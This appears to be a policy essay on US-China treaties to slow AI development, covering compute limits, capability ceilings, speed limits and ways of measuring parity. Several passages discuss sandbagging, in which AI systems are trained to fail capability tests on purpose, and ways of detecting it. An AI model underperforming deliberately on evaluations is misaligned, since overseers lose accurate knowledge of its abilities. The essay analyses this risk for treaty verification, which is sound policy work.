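Joint control of the chip supply is central to "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, sets out the plan's terms. The two governments would control where new chips go, track down existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The group estimates that the governments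 could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

This arrangement would give the two governments most of what they need to enforce a ratio, since they would know the size of each stock and could decide how many new chips each side receives. But if the deal ended, a state that had spent years adding chips for permitted uses could turn them all to AI development at once. The AI Futures Project calls this stock "dry tinder" in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026.

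*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would advance on the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the threat applies to compute built after the deal, so the older stocks would survive, and whichever state had more of them would be ahead when the race restarted. The scheme also assumes that each side could destroy its chips in time and that neither would treat an attack on its data centres abroad as an act of war.

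A simpler approach is to build fewer chips. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter preferred to restrict compute supply heavily while letting research into better methods continue, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Such restrictions would leave less hardware to fight over after a collapse, but would also sacrifice much of the economic benefit expected under Plan A.

Chips in ordinary computers and game consoles make the count harder because each is weak but their combined computing power is significant. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would leave these chips unrestricted unless production looked likely to roughly double. Governments might then require manufacturers either to trade permits under a fixed total or to redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI.

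Governments could also limit how each side divides its compute. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they mostly publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for making more capable AI. The project wrote the proposal for American law but thinks broadly similar rules could work internationally.

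Applying the same percentage cap to both states preserves the existing ratio between them. Under a 5 percent cap, a state with a million chips could use 50,000 to improve its AI, while one with 100,000 could use only 5,000. The cap would slow both down, so it might keep the gap from growing quickly. But the 70 percent of chips reserved for outside customers could still harm a rival, because those customers could include weapons manufacturers.

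The flexHEG papers of June 2025 propose a mutual veto over compute. FlexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) are secure components that enforce rules on what AI hardware can do. If these components accept new rules only when both governments approve, neither government can use its chips for a forbidden purpose on its own. Under the MIRI draft, human inspectors have a similar power over medium-sized training runs.

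A veto over changes to the rules leaves the existing rules in force when the parties fall out, and a state with more chips keeps its advantage in whatever those rules permit. A veto over everyday use, by contrast, would let either government shut down a large part of the other's economy, which would give it a new means of coercion. Few governments would accept that unless they had no other way to prevent something worse.

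### Data-centre power

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger (2026) proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. This limit would not require counting chips or training runs. Wenger does not suggest a figure. Other countries, which are far behind, could join and might be allowed to build more to serve their own people.

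Wenger argues that self-improving AI systems will need huge amounts of new capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay them considerably. Large data centres are also visible from space and give off a lot of heat. He thinks AI companies would also benefit, because their customers have not yet made full use of existing models and the cost of racing keeps rising.

A limit on new power would stop one state from rapidly outbuilding the other, but it would not affect existing data centres. If state A starts with 30 gigawatts and state B with 6, and each may add 5, A's advantage falls from 5:1 to about 3:1. If each may add in proportion to what it already has, the ratio stays at 5:1. "A limit on new gigawatts" could therefore mean either freezing the balance or letting the weaker side catch up.

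Electrical power is also an imprecise measure of compute. A state could double its capacity without building anything by replacing old chips with new ones that do twice as much per watt. This matters for the United States and China because American export controls restrict which chips China can buy, and the side with better chips would get more compute from the same electricity.

### Tested capability

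Under a capability limit, testers give an AI system tasks, and the treaty forbids systems that score above an agreed level. This is attractive because finding a more efficient method or hiding some chips would not entitle a state to a more capable system.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. They settled for limiting FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before it is trained. A government can order a developer to shut down a system that turns out to exceed a capability limit, but by then the system exists and the developer knows how to make another.

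Plan A starts with a pause on all new training and later introduces a capability ceiling. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise the ceiling together at the same rate, and companies make the resulting systems available worldwide. In the mid-2030s, both governments stop raising it at about the level of the best human minds and use systems at that level to work on making more advanced AI safe. The United States leads when the deal begins, so a common ceiling holds both countries to the same level, which *Introducing Plan A* gives as one reason for China to accept.

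A developer can also cheat on tests by training a system to do badly on them, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could usually catch this by giving the system extra training on the same tasks and by having other AI systems search the developer's records for signs of it. A rival state's testers would need a great deal of access to run either check.

How the ceiling would move is disputed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has plenty of detail on making compute visible but no decision procedures. This is a serious gap in a treaty about the balance of power. A state that expects to do better under a higher ceiling will want to raise it sooner, and if both states have to agree, the other can demand something in return.

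A capability ceiling also doesn't limit how many AI systems each side can run. If both sides have AI systems as good as a top scientist, the side with ten times the chips can run ten times as many. *Introducing Plan A* describes a version of this problem. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year with the help of AI and China's grew by 100 percent, and the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan would confine such growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Monitoring alone would not keep the growth rates equal, so the two governments would still need to agree on how much each zone could produce.

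The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk instead of capability. Outside assessors would estimate how likely a company's work was to end in disaster, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit such as 1 percent a month. This makes sense for safety, since a developer with better precautions could build more capable AI. But it could widen the gap between rival states, because the first to learn how to make powerful AI safe would also be the first allowed to build it.

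### The rate of improvement

Some proposals allow AI to keep improving but limit how quickly it can be used to improve itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such "speed limits" among five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a broader principle of pacing the frontier. According to Parekh, the law would apply that last principle by blocking the training or release of more capable models unless their safety and security improved to match.

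Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During those 14 days, it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January.

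Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give some quantitative support for that view. They tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development, which no one has been able to check.

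A stricter version from the AI Futures Project would bar companies from using an AI system to research new ones until nine months after its training ended. The project expects this rule to have the greatest effect if AI improves itself rapidly, because the systems available to researchers would be much weaker than the newest ones. People who doubt that AI will improve that fast might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to be a small burden.

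A speed limit on both states could reduce a power shift even if it left the leader in front. Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B, and the amount of work the best AI can do doubles every month. A's systems can then do 64 times as much as B's. If a speed limit lengthens the doubling time to two months and A is still six months ahead, A's systems can do only eight times as much. Slower progress could therefore help preserve peace without any agreement on parity.

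Amodei did not design his speed limit for this purpose. He opposes a pause, wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and supports export controls alongside talks with China. If only American companies had to wait, the rule would reduce their lead over Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. However, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models.

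Even a shared speed limit doesn't settle how many chips each state may have. It is also hard to define, because it depends on what counts as using a model for AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in training software is doing so, and perhaps so is one who asks it to study a safety problem. Auditors would have to make these judgments inside a rival's companies every day.

### Research

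Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea but necessary here, because AI could still improve through better methods if only compute were limited. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors under the draft agreement would no longer have to approve the run.

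Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most current AI, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Inspectors would monitor people and methods here. The MIRI authors think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used no new techniques. This might catch a programme that tried to use its findings in a monitored data centre. It would be less effective against a small team that developed an idea in secret and kept it until its government left the treaty.

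Plan A instead relies on what it calls total research transparency. Leading companies would publish their algorithms and let outsiders study their models, but they would not release the models for anyone to copy. A company would then have less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors could use immediately. Plan A also includes other measures to slow algorithmic progress.

The two approaches differ on what happens if someone discovers a very efficient way to make superintelligence. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* wanted to limit who could learn of new methods, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the method, and each could run the system in secret. Publishing the method would not solve this, because other governments and private groups would get it too. Either way, the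 treaty would depend on each side believing that the system was too dangerous to use.

Openness has one clear advantage over a ban for the balance between two states. It removes the edge a state gets from keeping a method secret, whereas under a ban only the state that cheats has that edge. But the state with more chips can do more with any method both know, so neither approach removes the need to limit compute.

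### Matching limits to power shifts

A ratio of installed compute covers more of these routes than any other single limit, because training, experiments and AI workers all need chips. Its main gaps are that it doesn't prevent a single giant training run or a secret breakthrough in methods. A treaty meant to preserve the balance would therefore do best to start with a limit on total compute, then add a cap on compute per training run or a capability ceiling. Research controls would be justified, despite their considerable drawbacks, if secret breakthroughs seemed likely to matter more than hardware.

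| Limit | What it counts | Power shift it prevents | Power shift it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per training run | FLOP used to train one system | One state trains a far larger system | More runs, more AI workers, better methods |
| Ratio of installed compute | Chips, in a common unit | One state does far more AI work in total | One giant training run, better methods |
| Required shares of compute | Percentage spent on each use | Both sides' progress speeds up suddenly and widens the gap | Any existing lead in chips |
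| Mutual veto over compute | Uses or rule changes that both sides approve | One state turns its chips to a forbidden use alone | Unequal numbers of chips in permitted uses |
| Limit on new data-centre power | Gigawatts added | One state rapidly outbuilds the other | Any existing lead, more efficient chips |
| Capability ceiling | Test results | One state has a much more capable system, whatever the method | More copies of permitted systems |
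| Waiting period | Days before a new system can help with AI research | AI that improves AI turns a short lead into a huge one | A steady lead, growth in chips |
| Ban on some research | Researchers' work and the methods they use | New methods make one side's chips far more productive | Secret research, unequal numbers of chips |
| Research transparency | Published methods | One state profits from a secret method | The side with more chips gains more from shared methods |

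## Measuring parity between rival states

A treaty that sets a ratio has to specify what the ratio measures. In 2026 the United States had roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, and its best models were about seven months ahead. On one widely quoted leaderboard, its top model scored only 2.7 percent higher. Negotiators would see an enormous American lead if they relied on the compute figure, but might conclude from the leaderboard that the two countries were already at parity.

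A good measure has to track usable power, meaning what a state could do to a rival with its AI. The rival has to be able to check it, and neither side should be able to change its score much without changing its real strength. Finke sets out similar criteria for deciding when to relax an AI agreement, and warns that conditions both sides can check are usually less accurate. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition, whatever its purpose.

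Rivals can tolerate some shift in strength before war becomes attractive, so a treaty only needs a measure accurate enough to show when the shift is getting close to that point.

### Counting chips

In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) measure a country's compute by adding up its AI chips, weighted by effectiveness. They estimate that the United States had 9 to 12 times as much compute as China in April 2026.

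Analysts usually express such totals in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by an H100's. Both figures have to use the same number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. ChinaTalk uses an 8-bit format, but China's official total uses a 16-bit one. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts that total at 788 exaflops (7.88 × 10²⁰ operations a second) in June 2025, which equals about 790,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's figure for China is higher, at 2.7 million, partly because it includes smuggled chips and Western cloud computing that Chinese firms rent. Two governments would have to agree on a number format and on which chips to count before they could compare their declarations.

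Peak speed is also only a rough guide to what a chip can do, because memory and software matter too. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100 even though it runs large models faster. The formula may instead overrate Chinese chips. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often use different software systems, which slows developers down. A state could exploit the formula by designing chips with modest peak speeds and excellent memory. Negotiators could instead rate chips by how fast they run a set of test jobs, but they would have to agree on which jobs to use.

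Outsiders also disagree about how many chips China has. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. An American lead of 10 to 1 on that estimate would be about 12 to 1 at the low end and 7 to 1 at the high end.

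These errors are large, but independent methods give similar answers. A second ChinaTalk writer, who had not seen the first estimate, ignored chip shipments and estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need. The result was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the first, though the writer acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Epoch AI likewise made two estimates of smuggling, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from evidence of chips on sale inside China, and they overlapped substantially.

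Outsiders seem able to estimate China's computing to within a factor of two or so, even though China publishes little. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as a lower bound for that reason. A treaty with declarations and inspections should produce a better count.

Phillips-Robins and Tan discuss a proposal to base American chip exports on an annual estimate of the compute ratio. They warn that one bad estimate would distort a year of sales, and that the chips sold would last for several years. They advise officials to decide in advance whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be worse. The two sides of a treaty would disagree about this, because each would rather overestimate its rival's compute than underestimate it.

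A country's total compute is also a poor measure of how much its leading developers use. Epoch AI finds that the top AI companies don't use much of the world's AI compute, so two states with equal stocks could be making very unequal efforts to build the most advanced systems. The total is the better figure for preventing breakout, though, because a government that left the treaty could move chips from online shopping to AI research fairly quickly.

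### Power, spending and researchers

Electricity use is easier to observe than chips, but it does not show how efficient the chips are. The House Select Committee on China (2025) noted that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms a comparable Nvidia system only by linking more than five times as many chips. The committee quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints".

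Spending is a poor measure of parity because money buys more in some countries than in others. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found that one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Governments can also hide military projects inside other budgets, so a rival could not easily check the total.

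If negotiators counted research instead, China might be ahead. Caixin Global reports that the country leads in AI publications, with 41 percent of the top papers. A count of researchers would be easy to manipulate, since a state could change job titles or tell its scientists to stop publishing. The count will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

### Test scores and months of lag

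The 2.7 percent figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

Expressing the 39-point difference as a percentage is not meaningful because Arena's ratings, like those in chess, have an arbitrary starting point. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same difference would be 8.4 percent. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

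Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, publishes a different benchmark gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026 and then fell to 6 percent. China Daily reported that it was around 3 percent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

A composite index combines many tests into one score. CAISI (2026) adapted a method that psychologists use to compare students who have taken different exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

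p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. This gap is far bigger than the one Arena's voters found, although the two comparisons involve different models and were made about a month apart.

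The size of the gap also depends on which abilities count, so two states could accept the same test results and still disagree about how far apart they are. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 came within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

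Lag in months is easier to understand. It is the time since the leader released a model about as good as the follower's newest one. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the same model appeared to be only two months behind. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR.

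Lag also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model released that June with earlier American ones. The Chinese model's overall ability matched that of a model from December, but its hacking ability matched that of one from February. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found it about four months behind in hacking.

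The size of the measured gap also depends on the method of calculation. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare long-run trends, but concedes that the result depends on how one fits them and that the approach can hide a sudden jump. A lead measured in months doesn't translate directly into power either, because a six-month lead is worth much more when AI is improving quickly.

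Success on practical tasks is probably the closest of these measures to usable power. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, beat the best American models on Arena at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

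Even this test measures only one military use of AI, and no one was defending the simulated network. A treaty based on such tests would also require each government to let its rival examine the systems it most wants to keep secret.

### How far the estimates disagree

Estimates of American and Chinese compute vary widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead counts chips by their owners' nationality, and leaves out smuggled chips and rented computing. On that basis, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies held over 70 percent.

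| Measure | United States compared with China | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chips weighted by effectiveness (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | 9–12 to 1 | April 2026 |
| Chips by country where they ended up (Epoch AI) | About 7 to 1 | 2022 to October 2026 |
| Chips by owner, five US companies only (Epoch AI) | About 14 to 1 | End of 2025 |
| Known AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 5 to 1 | 2025 |
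| Arena rating (Stanford HAI) | 2.7 percent higher | March 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's benchmark gap (China Daily) | About 3 percent ahead | October 2026 |
| Composite index (Epoch AI) | 7 months ahead on average | 2023 to 2025 |
| Composite index, DeepSeek V4 (CAISI) | 8 months ahead | April 2026 |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack (UK AISI and CAISI) | 28.5 to 17 | July 2026 |

Much of the disagreement among estimates of compute comes from different rules about whose chips to count, which a treaty could settle. A more fundamental problem is that compute and capability give different measures of the gap between states. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a tenfold lead in compute equals about 25 months of growth, but Chinese models trail by only seven or eight months.

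Both figures can be right. A follower can learn from the leader's models and get more out of each chip, so its best model may be nearly as good as the leader's. But with less compute, the follower can't run as many copies of its model or as many experiments. Compute is therefore the better measure of how much AI work a state can do, while test scores better measure how good its best system is.

Capability estimates also change quickly. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University dean, who put the lead at two to three months. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A treaty that set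 quotas by the latest gap would have been renegotiated several times in that period.

### Why test scores make weak treaty units

Testers can only examine the models they are given. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap compares publicly released models, but companies may have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic disclosed its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, before releasing it. Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on PortBench in CAISI's July results, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8, the company's public flagship until June. A rival that saw only Opus 4.8 would have badly underestimated Anthropic's capabilities.

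Developers now mostly want high scores. Stanford HAI describes models that had seen test questions during training, and notes accusations, which Meta disputed, that the company used special versions of a model to climb the rankings. Under a treaty that capped capabilities or gave the weaker side extra chips, a state would instead benefit from looking weak, and could train its systems to fail tests on purpose.

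A state might not need to do that. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards before testing them, because a model that refuses to help with hacking gets a low score for hacking. A government could leave the safeguards on and submit a genuine score that understated what its model could do.

Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and how much text a model may process. If a treaty banned models that scored above 80 percent on some test, the choice of setup could decide whether a new model was legal, for example if it scored 90 percent with a setup adapted to it but 70 percent with the standard one. CAISI found that even omitting the developer's short instructions on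 how to format answers lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent.

Negotiators could write one testing setup into the treaty, but it might suit one country's models better than the other's. Tests can also become outdated or prove faulty. Stanford HAI reports that models take only months to master some tests that their designers expected to last for years, and that 42 percent of the questions in one popular mathematics test were invalid. Governments would have to keep agreeing on new tests, knowing each time which side the change would help.

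### The objection that AI has no tonnage

Sceptics doubt that any unit would work. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, argues that no one can count a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in a way that reflects what the model can do. It concludes that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. Their paper, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. They argue that states compete through processor time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that neither inspections nor ceilings would work on any of these. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see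 no change in what the state owned. (The two disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that makes this argument.)

R Street is right about parameters, but the main treaty proposals would count compute. Dodge and Hochberg instead propose strict export controls on chips, cloud computing and manufacturing equipment, which would also require governments to track compute. Some American politicians already want to use a compute ratio. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wanted to hold China's total compute to 10 percent of America's. It is hard to argue that governments can count compute well enough for export controls but not for a treaty, though this doesn't prove that anyone can measure the ratio accurately.

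The negotiators in Washington also had to construct their measure of naval strength. They defined tonnage as the weight of a ship manned and equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, so a navy could carry extra fuel for long voyages without using up its quota. Tonnage did not account for speed, armour or the skill of the crew. The parties did not treat it as a full account of their strength, since Japan accepted a lower quota in return for limits on Pacific bases. For battleships, though, tonnage met their need for a number that was hard to fake and close enough to what they feared.

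This rebuts the claim that a treaty is impossible without a perfect unit, but chips differ from battleships in two important ways. A ton of battleship was worth about as much in 1930 as in 1922, whereas better algorithms let the same chip do more every year. Battleships also had few peaceful uses, while a cap on chips would limit hospitals and banks along with armies, which makes it much harder to accept. The problem of one model having many uses is less serious for a cap on total compute, because inspectors could count chips without knowing what each one was doing.

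States could therefore define parity in compute well enough for a treaty, as long as they did not mistake it for parity in power. Test scores would be more useful as a warning than as a unit for measuring parity. If Chinese models began to outscore American ones while China kept to its share of chips, the United States would know that the ratio no longer protected it.

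## Setting the ratio when one side is ahead

Two states that agree to count compute still have to decide how much each may hold. The United States has roughly ten times as much as China, so under almost any limit it would either keep a large lead or give up part of it. The two states could freeze their present positions, set the same ceiling for both, or agree on a ratio that narrows over several years.

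### Freeze, equal ceiling or convergence

Suppose the leader has 10 million AI chips, the follower has 1 million, and their agreement runs for ten years.

| Terms | Leader's chips after ten years | Follower's chips after ten years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 million | 10 million | Up to 10 million | As low as 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 to 1 |
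| Convergence to two to one, with the leader frozen | 10 million | 5 million | 2 to 1 |

Under a freeze, the leader keeps what it has and gives up only further growth, but that can be a large sacrifice if its lead was widening. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis that puts the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's output of computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that is right, the United States might refuse a freeze because it could expect a bigger lead without one. The follower might refuse because it would give up its chance to catch up for as long as the agreement lasted.

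The effect of an equal ceiling depends on how high it is. If the leader has 10 million chips, a ceiling at that level would make it give up future growth and its claim to stay ahead, while the follower would give up only the chance to overtake. At 1 million, the leader would also have to destroy or hand over nine-tenths of its stock. The leader might well refuse either ceiling, since both could end its advantage. The follower has less reason to refuse, but a high ceiling could be worth little to it. A follower such as China would be allowed 10 million chips but would not be given any, and American export controls would still stop it from buying the best ones.

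The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling on training runs for both countries, and both have already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues accept that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They list that among the drawbacks of their plan, along with useful AI that would not be built and secrets that inspections might leak, but judge that racing to superintelligence would be worse. They also think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so by their estimate the United States would be giving up a short lead. Under the draft, it would keep its much larger stock of chips.

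With convergence, the leader gives up its advantage on a schedule and the follower accepts a weaker position in the meantime. The follower's stock would have to grow by about 17 percent a year to go from 1 million chips to 5 million in ten years. If the leader's stock also grew, by 10 percent a year, the follower's would have to grow by 29 percent a year to reach the same ratio. The gap between them would then widen from 9 million chips to 13 million. A state that cares about the absolute gap could therefore see a converging ratio as a growing threat.

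Convergence is itself a power shift, so the leader might also refuse if it happens too fast. In the earlier example, two states divide 100 in each of three periods and each loses 10 by fighting. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' chips. A leader with ten times its rival's chips then has a 91 percent chance, so war now is worth about 263 to it. If an equal ceiling cuts that chance to 50 percent in the second period, the leader can get at most 190 by keeping the peace, so it fights. But if the ratio falls more slowly, to about 6.3 to 1 in the second period and 2.7 to 1 in the third, peace can be worth as much to the leader as war.

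However, the follower would have to concede everything at stake in the first two periods to make the leader wait. Nobody knows how chips translate into the odds of winning, and the losses from a war between nuclear powers would far exceed 10, so these ratios are no guide to an actual treaty. They still suggest that a leader could tolerate a gradual loss of its advantage even if it would resist a sudden one.

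### The argument that a frozen lead is illegitimate

The usual objection to a freeze goes like this:

1. A freeze turns a temporary advantage into a permanent right.
2. The follower agrees only because it is under pressure.
3. The leader gains more from the deal.
4. A deal with these features is illegitimate, so the follower may fairly reject it or leave it later.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. Applied to AI, this rule leaves the United States free to be ahead and China free to catch up. A freeze takes away China's freedom to catch up while the United States keeps its lead, so the objection is correct about a freeze with no end date.

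A time limit may not solve the problem, because even a short freeze could be decisive if the most important advances happen during it. Anthropic expects transformative AI systems by 2028 and thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, questions whether the competition will be settled in so short a window. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected such systems in 2026 or 2027. China would lose little from a two-year freeze if ChinAI is right, but could lose almost everything if Anthropic is. American leaders can't plausibly tell voters that the next two years will decide the century while telling Beijing that a two-year freeze is only temporary.

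If the old ratio stays in force after the time limit until both sides agree on a new one, the leader can keep it in place by declining to agree. The follower is better protected if the limits lapse automatically or move to a ratio that the treaty already specifies.

**Consent under pressure.** One reply is that China would be free to say no. States almost always negotiate under pressure, and if that made an agreement illegitimate, few arms treaties would be legitimate. A better test is whether the leader threatens to make the follower worse off than it would otherwise have been. It is usually coercive to threaten to take away something the other side is entitled to, but not to decline to do it a favour.

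The American and Chinese governments have different ideas of what is normal in the AI chip trade. Offering to sell China some of the best American chips in return for a freeze is an ordinary bargain if the United States has no duty to sell them. But if open trade is normal, export controls are already a punishment, and lifting them in return for a freeze looks like extortion. A negotiator could avoid some of this dispute by offering China something it never had, such as a guaranteed supply of chips.

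**Unequal gains.** The main reply to concerns about unequal gains is that both sides face the same danger. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system out of human control could cause nationwide chaos in China and so threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It adds that Chinese leaders probably think such a system is most likely to come from an American company rushing its work. China would then gain a good deal from an agreement that slowed American development, even if the United States stayed ahead.

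This is a good reason for China to want some limit, but it doesn't justify a ten-to-one limit, since an equal ceiling would reduce the danger just as well. The United States could answer that it would never sign an equal ceiling, so the choice is between an unequal limit and none. That may be true, but the answer relies on American bargaining power, and the objection is that the United States is using that power to lock in its lead.

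Compensation could even out the gains, for example by giving the follower more chips over time, access to the leader's models, or military restrictions in an area it cares about. The leader's gains also depend on what would have happened without a deal. Freezing the ratio of chips holds the United States back if its lead is widening, but holds China back if China is catching up. Each government would probably argue that the trend was in its own favour, because that would make the freeze look like a concession.

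The argument succeeds against a permanent freeze without compensation. It is much weaker against a freeze that ends on a fixed date and gives the follower something valuable, unless the agreement covers the years that matter most.

### Japan's experience with 5:5:3

The Washington treaty of 1922 had an end date and included compensation, but a powerful group in Japan still hated it. Japan had demanded 70 percent of American naval strength because its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and the planners thought they could win. At the treaty's 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as strong, and they thought they would lose.

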